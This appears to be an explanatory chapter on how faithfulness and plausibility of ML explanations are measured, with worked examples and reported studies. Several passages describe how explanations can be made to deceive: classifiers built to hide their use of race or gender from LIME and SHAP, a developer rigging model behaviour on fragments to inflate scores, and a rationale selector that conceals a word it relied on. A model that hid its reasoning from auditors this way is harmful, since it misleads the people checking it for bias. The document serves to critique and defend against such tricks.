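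Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that for each way of choosing the perturbations, some explanation method gets the best possible result by construction. If the perturbations are normally distributed noise around the input, that method is LIME, and as the noise shrinks it becomes the gradient. If they are suitably weighted swaps between the input's values and average values, it is SHAP. Comparing LIME and SHAP by such a measure therefore partly compares each method's assumptions with the measure's own.

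For tables, the most common measures are two prediction gaps. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, adds random noise to the top $k$ features and averages the absolute change in output over $m$ noisy copies $\tilde{x}_j$:

$$\text{PGI} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big|f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_j)\big|$$

PGU, the gap on unimportant features, perturbs the remaining features instead, so a smaller value is better. Rawal and colleagues extend their argument to PGI, but it fits PGI less well because PGI depends only on which features rank highest, not on their scores.

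### Three words and two rankings

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 that the phrase "not only brilliant" is praise. Deleting some of the words gives the following probabilities.

| Words kept | Probability of praise |
|---|---|
| not only brilliant | 0.95 |
| brilliant | 0.90 |
| only | 0.60 |
| not only | 0.85 |
| not brilliant | 0.55 |

One explanation highlights "brilliant" and another highlights "only". The first does better on sufficiency, because the model's score falls by 0.05 (from 0.95 to 0.90) when "brilliant" is the only word kept, and by 0.35 (from 0.95 to 0.60) when "only" is. The second does better on comprehensiveness, because removing "only" lowers the score by 0.40 (from 0.95 to 0.55), while removing "brilliant" lowers it by 0.10 (from 0.95 to 0.85).

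"Brilliant" is enough for the model to predict praise, but the model still predicts praise without it because people who write "not only" usually say something good next. "Only" is weak evidence by itself, but deleting it turns the phrase into a negation. Sufficiency is useful for finding what evidence was enough, and comprehensiveness for finding which single deletion would undo the verdict.

The example needs three words. With two, removing one word leaves exactly the other, so the two measures always favour the same word. It might also seem to need a negation, since adding "not" to "brilliant" lowers the probability. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that it doesn't. They construct a model with four features whose score never falls when a feature is added, and which gives the full input a score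 of 20. Three explanations of that output get these results:

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best of the three by one measure. The attribution scores in the top row are 12, 3, 2 and 1. They equal the drops in the model's score when each feature is removed alone, so the explanation's infidelity is zero. But the model's score is only 1 when just features 1 and 2 are present. Feature 1 adds 12 when the other three features are all present, but only 1 when feature 2 is the only other feature present.

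### Why a fall in the score can mislead

The main fault of these measures is that they feed the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. No real review consists of the single word "only", so the 0.60 in the table may be what the classifier returns for any meaningless fragment. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) notes that sufficiency and comprehensiveness are in general more effective than other measures but suffer from this out-of-distribution problem, and links it to "hard" perturbation, in which a word is either wholly present or wholly absent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with the usual replacements for an absent word, such as a row of zeros or a random word. The change in output then reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs, which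 may have little to do with the word's role in the original.

Suppose that deleting a random fifth of a review's words lowers a classifier's score by 0.30 on average, and that deleting the fifth that an explanation highlights lowers it by 0.35. The comprehensiveness is 0.35, but 0.30 of that may come from the damage to the text. Comparing every result with random deletion is a sensible precaution but not a complete answer, because some deletions damage a text more than others. For example, removing a review's verbs makes it stranger than removing its articles, whichever words the model relied on.

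Deleting words can also understate their importance. A model has to return something for an empty text, and if its default is "positive", deleting words from a positive review may hardly change the result, even when the model relied on them.

A developer could also manipulate these measures, because they depend on how the model behaves on fragments that don't occur in normal use. The developer could add a rule that detects missing words and returns a probability of one half. The model's answers on normal text would stay the same, but every explanation of a prediction with a probability of 0.95 would get a comprehensiveness of 0.45, even one that highlights irrelevant words.

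### Repairs and their costs

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed the most thorough fix in 2019. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest from the training and test data, trains a new model on what is left and records how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained with those features missing, the altered test inputs resemble its training data. However, ROAR requires a training run for every method and every amount of removal, and the result describes a different model from the deployed one. If the deployed model uses only the yearly column in the lender's table with yearly and monthly income, a model retrained without that column can use monthly income equally well, and yearly income appears not to matter. ROAR therefore measures which information a training procedure can't replace, which doesn't show a person refused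 by the deployed model which features that model used.

Another approach is to replace features with realistic values instead of deleting them. In a table, researchers can use values that the feature takes elsewhere in the data. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) does this in one version of PGI. Each value is then realistic, but the combination may not be, as with the applicant aged 20 who has 25 years of employment. For text, a language model can fill the gap with a word that fits. The result then depends on this second model, which may also put back what the researcher took out. A model completing "not … brilliant" could well insert "only", and the probability of praise would stay at 0.95. This method measures what a word adds to its context, so it understates the effect of any word that is easy to guess from the context.

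Normalised AOPC corrects for the fact that the range of possible scores varies between models and inputs. In the toxicity example, deleting the identity word first and the insult second gives an AOPC of (0 + 0.44 + 0.55)/3 = 0.33, and the opposite order gives 0.21. A second classifier might give each of the two words a weight of 1.25. Its probabilities for the full comment and for the comment without either word would be the same as the first classifier's, but both orders would give 0.27. A perfect ranking would therefore get 0.33 on one model and 0.27 on the other, and the raw scores would wrongly suggest that the second model's explanation was less faithful. Normalising rescales the scores for each model and input so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1. This fails for the second classifier, because its best and worst scores are equal and the formula divides by zero.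 A 200-word review has too many orders to try them all, so a program has to approximate the best and worst scores. Normalising also doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs, since the model is still run on the same fragments.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs change how the model is trained. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore texts in which a mask symbol replaces anywhere from none to all of the words, so it learns to treat a mask as an unknown word. A word's attribution score is how much the output's logit falls when the word is masked. Madsen and colleagues consider an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effect of an intervention and the intervention is of a kind used in the model's training. Deleting words from an ordinary classifier's input fails the second condition. Earlier work had met that condition by fine-tuning existing models on masked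 inputs.

Unlike ROAR, this method tests the model that people will use, but only those who control the training can apply it. Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance, because the model also has a layer of labelled concepts. Like occlusion, masking one word at a time misses redundant words.

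### How far the measures agree in practice

Shanklin and colleagues report that Richard Tomsett and others (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics to measures for image heat maps, and found that the measures did not all capture the same notion of fidelity. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give an example for text in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. They used four methods to explain one prediction about the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked first and occlusion last by the fraction of words one must delete to change the prediction, but ranking by sufficiency reversed their positions.

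Chan and colleagues then tested how often each measure distinguished a real explanation from random numbers. They trained two kinds of text classifier, a BERT transformer and a simpler convolutional network (CNN), on two sets of film reviews and one of news articles. For each classifier and data set, they drew 8,000 pairs, each containing one explanation from LIME, occlusion, gradients or integrated gradients and one made of random numbers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each measure rated the real explanation as more faithful, averaged over the three data sets.

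| Measure | What it records | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in score without the top words | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in score with only the top words | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Monotonicity | Whether more important words raise the score more as they are added back | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Fraction of words | Share of top words to delete before the predicted class changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
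| Correlation | Whether attribution scores match the effect of removing each word | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Top word | Whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1 | 10.5 |

If a measure never produced a tie, guessing would score 50. The result for the top word is low because deleting one word seldom changes the predicted class. Real and random explanations therefore usually tie, and ties count as failures. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute. These two measures need five runs of the model per explanation, while monotonicity and correlation need one run per word, or about 193 for the average review in the longer film data set.

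Even comprehensiveness did not rank the real explanation higher in about a quarter of the pairs. It is unclear how many of these are errors. Chan and colleagues assume that a real explanation is almost always more faithful than random numbers, but LIME can fail on a particular input, and a random ordering of the words in a short sentence may happen to be good. The design also favours measures that resemble the explanation methods. For example, a word's occlusion score is exactly the comprehensiveness of a rationale containing only that word. So the test is good evidence against a measure that does badly, but weaker evidence for one that does well.

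Barr and colleagues at the bank Capital One ran a similar comparison on tabular data, using one synthetic and four public data sets. They combined three explanation methods (two versions of SHAP, and integrated gradients) with four baselines, and ranked the resulting explanations by three measures. The first was PGI. The second, an ablation measure, perturbs features in order of importance and tracks the loss of accuracy over the whole data set. The third, bottleneck distance, perturbs nothing and compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the others. The rankings would correlate perfectly if all three measures captured faithfulness, but Barr and colleagues found little consensus among them.

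Barr and colleagues also ran an experiment using logistic regression, where the correct explanation is known to be each feature's value times its coefficient. They shuffled a growing fraction of these explanations among the inputs, which should make a good measure's scores steadily worse. The ablation measure's scores did get steadily worse, but bottleneck distance did not fall steadily until half of the explanations were assigned to the wrong inputs, and PGI did not follow the expected order at all.

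PGI probably fails because it adds noise of the same size to every continuous feature, and in a linear model the effect of that noise on the logit depends only on the coefficient. The shuffled explanations differ from the correct ones in the feature values, which have almost no effect on PGI. As in the example of the two investments, PGI measures sensitivity, while the explanations in the experiment describe contributions.

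A more serious problem is that PGI can rank explanations differently depending on how the input is perturbed. On a data set of spam emails, Barr and colleagues used PGI to compare integrated gradients with different baselines. A baseline taken from the opposite class ranked first when they perturbed up to 11 features, one taken from the training data ranked first for 12 to 41, and the median ranked first after that. No theory determines how many features to perturb. At one fixed setting, random explanations ranked above those with the median baseline when they used normally distributed noise, and the order changed again when they drew the replacements from the data. Bottleneck distance has a different defect, which Barr and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation scores better if it resembles the other candidates, so if most of them are bad, the measure will probably select a bad one.

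*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) reports similar problems in SHAP and LIME explanations. The researchers trained 85 models on each of two data sets, California house prices and wine ratings. They kept the models whose error was within 15 per cent of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then shifted single features by a fixed amount and compared the effects with the SHAP and LIME scores. In 6 per cent of tests on houses and 20 to 26 per cent on wine, the highest-scoring feature did not move the output more than the lowest-scoring one. Between 26 and 33 per cent of the features with scores near zero still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the test's tolerance. For the top two features, the ratio of the scores did not match the ratio of the effects in 33 to 70 per cent of cases.

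The attribution scores therefore showed fairly well which features had the most and the least effect, but were a poor guide to the size of the effects. Some of the failures arise because SHAP compares an input with the average and was not designed to predict the effect of a fixed shift. LIME, which fits the model's behaviour around the input, ranked the effects a little better on both data sets. Spieker and colleagues also looked at pairs of models for which SHAP ranked different features first, about a tenth of all pairs. If the models really differed in this way, each should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. This did not hold in 66 to 76 per cent of these pairs, which suggests that many of the differences came from SHAP rather than the models.

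A model's accuracy is also not a reliable sign that its explanations are good. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, SHAP and feature removal on 32 data sets, and compared inputs that every model classified correctly with inputs that every model got wrong. Better predictive performance did not always come with better explanations. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the data set and the distribution of its features, so a good result on one data set is little reason to trust the same method on another.

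### Different claims or bad measurements

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement is to be expected. They describe each measure by three choices: the set of altered inputs on which the model runs, the rule for assessing what counts in the explanation's favour, and the way of combining the assessments into one number, such as an average or a correlation.

Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, between the model's score on the full input and its score when the rationale is removed. A fall in the score counts in the explanation's favour. AOPC also counts a fall in the explanation's favour, but averages over a sequence of removals. Sufficiency compares the full input with the rationale alone, and a fall counts against the explanation. Infidelity averages over random perturbations and penalises the difference between the predicted and actual changes in the score. Shanklin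 and colleagues rewrote eight measures in this form and proved that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. ROAR doesn't fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

They conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't settle these choices. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but a heat map doesn't make clear what the claim is. A highlight on "brilliant" could mean that the word was necessary for the model's output or that it was sufficient. The first claim is doubtful, while the second is nearly true, so two measures may give different results for the same highlight and both be correct. Choosing between them requires deciding what readers should learn from the explanation, as Shanklin and colleagues do for the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants.

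Shanklin and colleagues quote a harsher conclusion from a 2025 study by Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some fidelity measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". On this view, the measures are all meant to measure the same quantity, and some fail to do so.

The rewriting doesn't refute that view by itself, because almost any formula that compares a model's outputs, even a worthless one, can be split into comparisons, a rule and an average. Shanklin and colleagues accept that measurement error exists, for example when two procedures approximate the same set of comparisons differently. They leave open whether a choice such as the replacement for a missing feature is part of the claim or part of the error.

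A reasonable way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the two settings test different claims about the model. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness do, as do sensitivity and contribution, so even PGI's failure in the shuffling experiment is partly a case of applying the wrong test. But someone who highlights 11 features is not making a claim that becomes false when the test perturbs 12, and an explanation of how a film review was classified is not a claim about how the classifier treats ungrammatical fragments. When the ranking changes for reasons like these, the measurement is bad, and a better definition of "faithful" will not fix it.

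If developers may choose the claim, they can also choose the measure that makes their explanation look best. In the three-word example, a developer who prefers to highlight "only" can report comprehensiveness and leave out sufficiency. The choice is therefore credible only if the developer makes and justifies it before seeing the results.

### Testing explanations on real data only

Rawal and colleagues avoid strange inputs by leaving the input unchanged. Under their measure, AXE, an explanation is good if the features it ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. For each input, the procedure takes the $n$ features with the largest attribution scores and finds the $k$ rows of the data set that are closest to the input on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output from the model's outputs for those rows. The AXE score is the share of inputs for which the prediction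 matches the model's output.

Their illustration has two features and four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model returns 1 when the first feature is positive and ignores the second. For the input (2, 2), an explanation that names the first feature leads to neighbours that all have output 1, so the prediction is right. An explanation that names the second feature leads to neighbours from both upper clusters, half with output 1 and half with 0, so the prediction is no better than a guess. PGI is zero for both explanations unless the noise is large enough to push the first feature below zero, and noise of that size mostly produces points far from any of the clusters.

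The main test uses models that base their decisions on race or gender but behave differently on artificial inputs, so that LIME or SHAP points to a harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from data on credit, reoffending and local crime rates. They wrote explanations by hand that named either the protected attribute or a harmless decoy, and checked which one each metric rated better. PGI rated a decoy better for 3 of the 10 models, and PGU did not rate the protected attribute better for 7. AXE rated the protected attribute better for all ten, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00 against 0.68 to 0.77 for the decoys.

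PGI did even worse than that count implies. For two of the models based on the reoffending data, it scored the protected attribute above the decoys but gave features outside the test more than ten times the protected attribute's score (0.067 against 0.006, and 0.075 against 0.006). The artificial inputs that distort the results of LIME and SHAP also affect measures that rely on such inputs. AXE is unaffected because it uses only the model's outputs on real rows. However, the test involves deliberate concealment, so it doesn't show whether a good faithfulness score predicts success at finding bias in ordinary models.

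Relying on real rows can also let a false explanation score nearly as high as a true one, a drawback this test doesn't reveal. Suppose a model refuses every applicant from one of two equally large groups, accepts every applicant from the other, and uses no other information. The applicants live in two districts, with 95 per cent of one group in the first and 95 per cent of the other group in the second. An explanation that names the group gets an AXE score of 1. An explanation that names the district is false, since the model doesn't use where people live. But it still scores 0.95, because nearly all the applicants in each district get the same decision and so the neighbours predict it correctly 95 per cent of the time. In the experiment, some of the true explanations scored only slightly higher than that.

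In the lender's table, yearly and monthly income are perfectly correlated, so an explanation that names the monthly column also gets an AXE score of 1, even if the model uses only the yearly one. AXE therefore rewards explanations that name features merely correlated with those the model uses. This is a serious weakness for a fairness audit, because the auditor may need to know whether a lender used race or a postcode that stands in for it.

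Rawal and colleagues did not test strongly correlated features. In their experiment, columns that the models ignored still scored between 0.53 and 0.79. This may be partly because of correlation and partly because one output was more common than the other. If a model accepts 80 per cent of applicants, neighbours chosen on an irrelevant feature can predict its decision 80 per cent of the time. An AXE score therefore means little without an irrelevant feature's score for comparison.

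*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents AXE as a way to tell apart models that perform equally well but work differently. AXE can do this only if the models' outputs differ somewhere in the data, because its only inputs are the rows, the model's outputs for them and the explanations. If two models agree on every row, any given set of explanations gets the same AXE score for both, even if one model uses yearly income and the other monthly.

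AXE can also undervalue features that the model does use. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Either feature alone predicts the output no better than a coin toss, so with $n = 1$ each gets about the same score as an irrelevant column. With $n = 2$, an explanation that names both features gets a score of 1. Rawal and colleagues suggest computing AXE for every $n$ and taking the area under the curve, which would catch this case but not the correlated columns.

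A measure that uses only real rows can't separate two features that always occur together. Finding out which one the model uses requires changing one while holding the other fixed, which creates an applicant who isn't in the data. For an ordinary model, this carries little risk if the change is modest and the new applicant is believable, such as a member of one group who lives in the other group's district. The risk is larger if the developer may have given the model special behaviour on unusual inputs. In that case, an auditor should give more weight to real applicants who already differ in only one of the two features, however few there are.

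## Measuring plausibility against human annotations

Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to mark the parts of an input that justify its label, then calculating how closely an explanation matches their marks. Once the marks exist, a program can score thousands of explanations against them.

Many researchers have relied on much weaker evidence. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. About a third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. One in five tested the method with users. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin and colleagues, 2023) adds that 181 of the papers included some quantitative evaluation, and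 that 68 of these measured plausibility, more than any other property. A plausibility score over a whole test set is better than a few chosen examples because it includes the bad ones, but it still measures whether explanations look right.

### Scores for text and images

Suppose a classifier labels the sentence "The plot is a dull, clumsy mess with flat jokes" as negative. Annotators mark "dull", "clumsy", "mess" and "flat". The explanation's four highest-scoring words are "dull", "plot", "mess" and "jokes", so two words match. Precision, the share of the explanation's words that the annotators marked, is 0.5. Recall, the share of the annotators' words that the explanation includes, is also 0.5. With $H$ for the human rationale and $E$ for the explanation's words, the two standard scores are

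$$F_1 = \frac{2|H \cap E|}{|H| + |E|} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.5, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H \cup E|} = \frac{2}{6} = 0.33.$$

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses two scores based on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Token F1 compares individual words. IOU F1 is stricter. It counts a highlighted passage as a match only if its intersection over union (IoU) with a marked passage is above 0.5, and then computes F1 from the matches.

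Both scores depend on how many words are taken from the top of the ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses the whole ranking. One way to compute it is to average the precision at each marked word. If "clumsy" is sixth in the example and "flat" is eighth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/6 and 4/8, which average 0.67. In a long text, a random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of words that the annotators marked, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

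None of these formulas includes the model. Suppose model A relies on "dull", "plot", "mess" and "jokes", because the negative reviews in its training data often discussed plots and jokes, while model B relies on the annotators' four words. The explanation above gets an F1 of 0.5 for both models, although it is exactly right about A and half wrong about B. An explanation that copies the annotators gets 1 for both, so for model A the false explanation scores higher than the true one.

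A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, covers the equivalents for images. In the pointing game, an explanation counts as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the region that people marked, and a method's score is its share of hits. Another measure adds up the attribution scores inside the marked region, usually as a share of the total. Researchers can also convert the heat map into a region and calculate its IoU with the marked region.

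Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, built a pair of image models like A and B. They trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits, for which weight times pixel value is an exact account of each pixel's contribution. The classifier's hit rate in the pointing game was 100 per cent. They then raised the weight of the top-left pixel by the same amount for all ten digits, so that this pixel always had the highest score. The classifications stayed the same, accuracy remained 79.51 per cent, and the explanation was still exact, but the hit rate fell to zero. The example is somewhat artificial, because a pixel that adds equally to every digit's score doesn't affect which digit the classifier chooses. But it shows that a perfectly faithful explanation can get the worst possible plausibility score.

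### What annotators marked in ERASER and HateXplain

ERASER brings together seven data sets of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Their marks depended on their instructions. In one data set, e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When the answer was "neither", annotators could mark words only in the second sentence, so an explanation that gives weight to the first sentence loses credit even if the model used that sentence.

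The original annotators of the film reviews did not have to mark all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to do so. The marked share of a review rose from about 7 per cent to 19 per cent. They also hired four medical professionals to annotate reports of clinical trials and Mechanical Turk workers to annotate Wikipedia passages. The Turk workers were paid 1.50 dollars for a task that took 21 minutes on average, which DeYoung and colleagues say was unintentionally low.

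Agreement between annotators was good. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 over six of the data sets. Each clinical-trial report had only one annotator, so agreement could not be measured there. Some of these figures are probably too high, because they compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes that annotator's own vote. The highest comes from only 24 documents, which members of the research team annotated.

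DeYoung and colleagues then scored several explanation methods on how well they matched the marks and on comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's score falls when the top words are removed. The table gives the results for the five data sets on which they used a BERT classifier.

| Data set | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: LIME | AUPRC: random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random |
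|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

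LIME has the highest comprehensiveness on every data set, but attention agrees better with the annotators on the first three. On the common-sense questions, LIME agrees with them less than a random ranking does. Someone who chose a method by its agreement with people would pick attention for the first three data sets, although deleting the words it selects changes the output much less than deleting the words LIME selects. Comprehensiveness somewhat favours LIME, since LIME also works by deleting words. Even so, comprehensiveness and agreement with annotators clearly measure different things.

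For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and had Mechanical Turk workers annotate them. They kept 253 of the 621 workers who took part in a pilot. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify the label. Some of these workers were justifying a label they had not chosen themselves.

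The workers often disagreed about the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.46, and all three workers chose different labels for 919 posts. Their highlights had an average IoU of 0.54, against a reported 0.36 for random sets of five words. That baseline seems high, because two random sets of five words from a post of average length (23 words) have an expected IoU of about 0.13. The workers may therefore have agreed more about the highlights, relative to chance, than the reported IoU figures suggest.

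An average of 0.54 also means that many annotators would fail the 0.5 threshold of IOU F1 if scored against each other. So the classifiers' explanations unsurprisingly got an IOU F1 of only 0.11 to 0.22, and a token F1 of 0.36 to 0.51. The most accurate classifier, which was right about 70 per cent of the time, had the lowest IOU F1.

Some of the labels may be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test labels. Two researchers reviewed these disagreements and judged 335 problematic, including posts labelled normal that insulted people for their identity. If they are right, at least 17 per cent of the test labels are doubtful. A highlight chosen to justify a wrong label is a poor standard for judging any explanation.

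HateXplain also shows why agreement with annotators is weak evidence of fairness. The three most common content words in the highlights of hateful posts are two slurs and "moslems", which names a religious group. Suppose a classifier flags every post that mentions Muslims. On a hateful post, a faithful explanation would highlight the group's name and match the annotators, so it would look reasonable even though the classifier is biased. The bias would be obvious on a harmless post that mentions the group, but annotators highlighted nothing in posts they considered normal, so there are no human highlights to compare with the explanation.

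### Expert marks on chest X-rays

Expert annotators might provide a firmer standard. The CheXlocalize benchmark contains 902 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, covering ten findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. According to *SHAMSUL* (2023), two board-certified radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined the relevant region for each finding recorded as present. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes another set of radiologists' annotations, which gives a human score to compare with the explanations.

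*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports pointing-game results for 520 of these findings. The explanations came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine a network's internal feature maps into a coarse heat map. The highest point of the heat map fell inside the outlined region for 57.5 per cent of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1 per cent with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the region for 88.8 per cent. The experts therefore largely agreed about where to look, while the heat maps often peaked elsewhere. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether Grad-CAM misidentified what the networks used or the networks used something other than the outlined regions.

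A high hit rate can also be misleading. On X-rays from another hospital, the convolutional network's heat maps found enlarged hearts 96.4 per cent of the time, but the heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) moved the boxes that explanation methods drew around findings, either to the centre of the image or to a random position. For enlarged hearts, a box at a fixed position succeeded every time by a lenient measure of overlap. Grad-CAM and a related method did better than the moved boxes for only two to four of seven findings on that hospital's images, and for two of eight on CheXlocalize. Three radiologists did better than the moved boxes for four to seven findings, which shows that it was possible to do so.

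Qiu also developed PACE, which multiplies the classifier's heat map by a second map from a network trained without diagnoses. The second map shows which parts of an X-ray look unusual compared with other patients' X-rays. In an exploratory comparison with boxes of equal area, PACE matched the radiologists' boxes better than the two older methods by a strict measure of overlap. But when Qiu covered patches of the image to see which ones affected the classifier, PACE was the least faithful of the three. This is understandable, since much of its map describes the patient's anatomy and not the classifier. PACE may be useful for finding disease, but its closer match to the radiologists' boxes would be misleading if presented as an improvement in explaining the classifier.

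### Agreement, convincingness and ease of understanding

Plausibility is defined as how convincing an explanation is, and agreement with annotators is only a substitute for that. In the film-review example, highlighting "dull" alone has an F1 of 0.4, because it misses three of the annotators' four words. The explanation that also highlights "plot" and "jokes" has an F1 of 0.5, yet most readers would probably find "dull" alone the more convincing reason for a negative label.

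Researchers can also measure how convincing an explanation is by asking people directly. Jin and colleagues asked neurosurgeons to rate, from 0 to 10, how closely the highlighted area in a heat map of a brain scan matched their clinical judgement. Such ratings apply to the particular explanation and don't require anyone to mark the image beforehand, but they are more expensive and depend on who is asked.

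An explanation can also be easy to understand without being convincing. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that tells bees from flies. If a heat map highlights the flower beneath the insect, the viewer can't tell what about that region mattered. A caption saying that the model used the flower makes the explanation clear, and the viewer can then see that the flower is a bad reason for identifying a bee.

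### Whether plausibility should be a goal

Jin and colleagues argue that developers should not choose explanation methods for their plausibility or train them to be plausible. An explanation is correct if it describes what the model did, whereas a human rationale describes how a person would decide. If a developer switches to a method with more plausible output without changing the model, the model's mistakes will also look more reasonable. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction "misleading".

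In a comparison of 16 methods on a model that grades brain tumours, the methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This follows largely from how "misleading" was defined. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility was far above the probability the model gave to the correct answer. All 16 methods explained the same predictions, so those probabilities were the same for every method, and a method with more plausible explanations was likely to have more of them count as misleading. The result is not much of an empirical discovery, but it illustrates well that pursuing plausibility can make explanations more plausible even when the model is wrong.

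The neurosurgeons' ratings give some support to the concern about trust. When their final decision agreed with the model's, they had given the heat map an average rating of 6.5, compared with 3.8 when it disagreed. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each scan was and still concluded that plausible explanations increase trust in individual predictions. But agreement could instead have raised the ratings, since a surgeon who already shared the model's diagnosis would be likely to approve of its heat map.

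Their theoretical argument does not depend on that result. Suppose a user either accepts the model's answer or ignores it and decides alone. Let the model be right with probability $a$ and the user with probability $h$. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, and the user accepts a share $q$ of its answers on that basis, the accuracy of the two together is

$$qa + (1 - q)h \le \max(a, h).$$

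If the doctor accepts the model's correct and wrong answers at the same rate, their combined accuracy is a weighted average of the model's accuracy and the doctor's, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time and an acceptance rate of 70 per cent, the result is 87 per cent, which is lower than the 90 per cent the doctor would get by accepting every answer. If the doctor instead accepts 80 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 30 per cent of its wrong ones, the accepted correct answers make up 72 per cent of all cases. The doctor decides another 25 per cent of cases alone and gets 80 per cent of those right, for a total of 92 per cent. Explanations can help in this way only if they look worse when the model is wrong. Real users' own knowledge of a case may also help them reject wrong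 answers whatever the explanation looks like, so the theorem does not rule out all benefit from working with a model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object on ethical grounds to designing explanations to persuade. People sometimes explain their actions to justify them, but someone who asks for an explanation of a model wants to understand its decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. Designing explanations to persuade therefore works against the person who receives them, and Jacovi and Goldberg compare such an explanation to a lie when the model is wrong.

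Their hypothetical example is a review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is "only disappointed" that the film is so short. One part of the system selects words, and a second part classifies the review from those words alone. The developers trained the first part to select the words that people would mark. People would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason for a negative label, so the first part learns not to select it. But it can still use "Iran" to predict that the review is negative, and then pass on only "disappointed". The highlight seems faithful because the second part uses only that word, and the reader sees an ordinary mistake about a negative word. Yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the label. The example shows how a demand for plausible reasons could hide the kind of dependence that a fairness audit is supposed to find.

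Explanations should be tested on people, who cannot use one they cannot understand. A faithful heat map scattered over half the pixels of an image, for example, is of little use to a doctor. This is one argument for plausibility. Jin and colleagues accept that familiar features make an explanation easier to understand, but they point out other ways to achieve this, such as the caption about the flower. The need for understandable explanations is therefore no reason to prefer one that names the insect over one that correctly names the flower.

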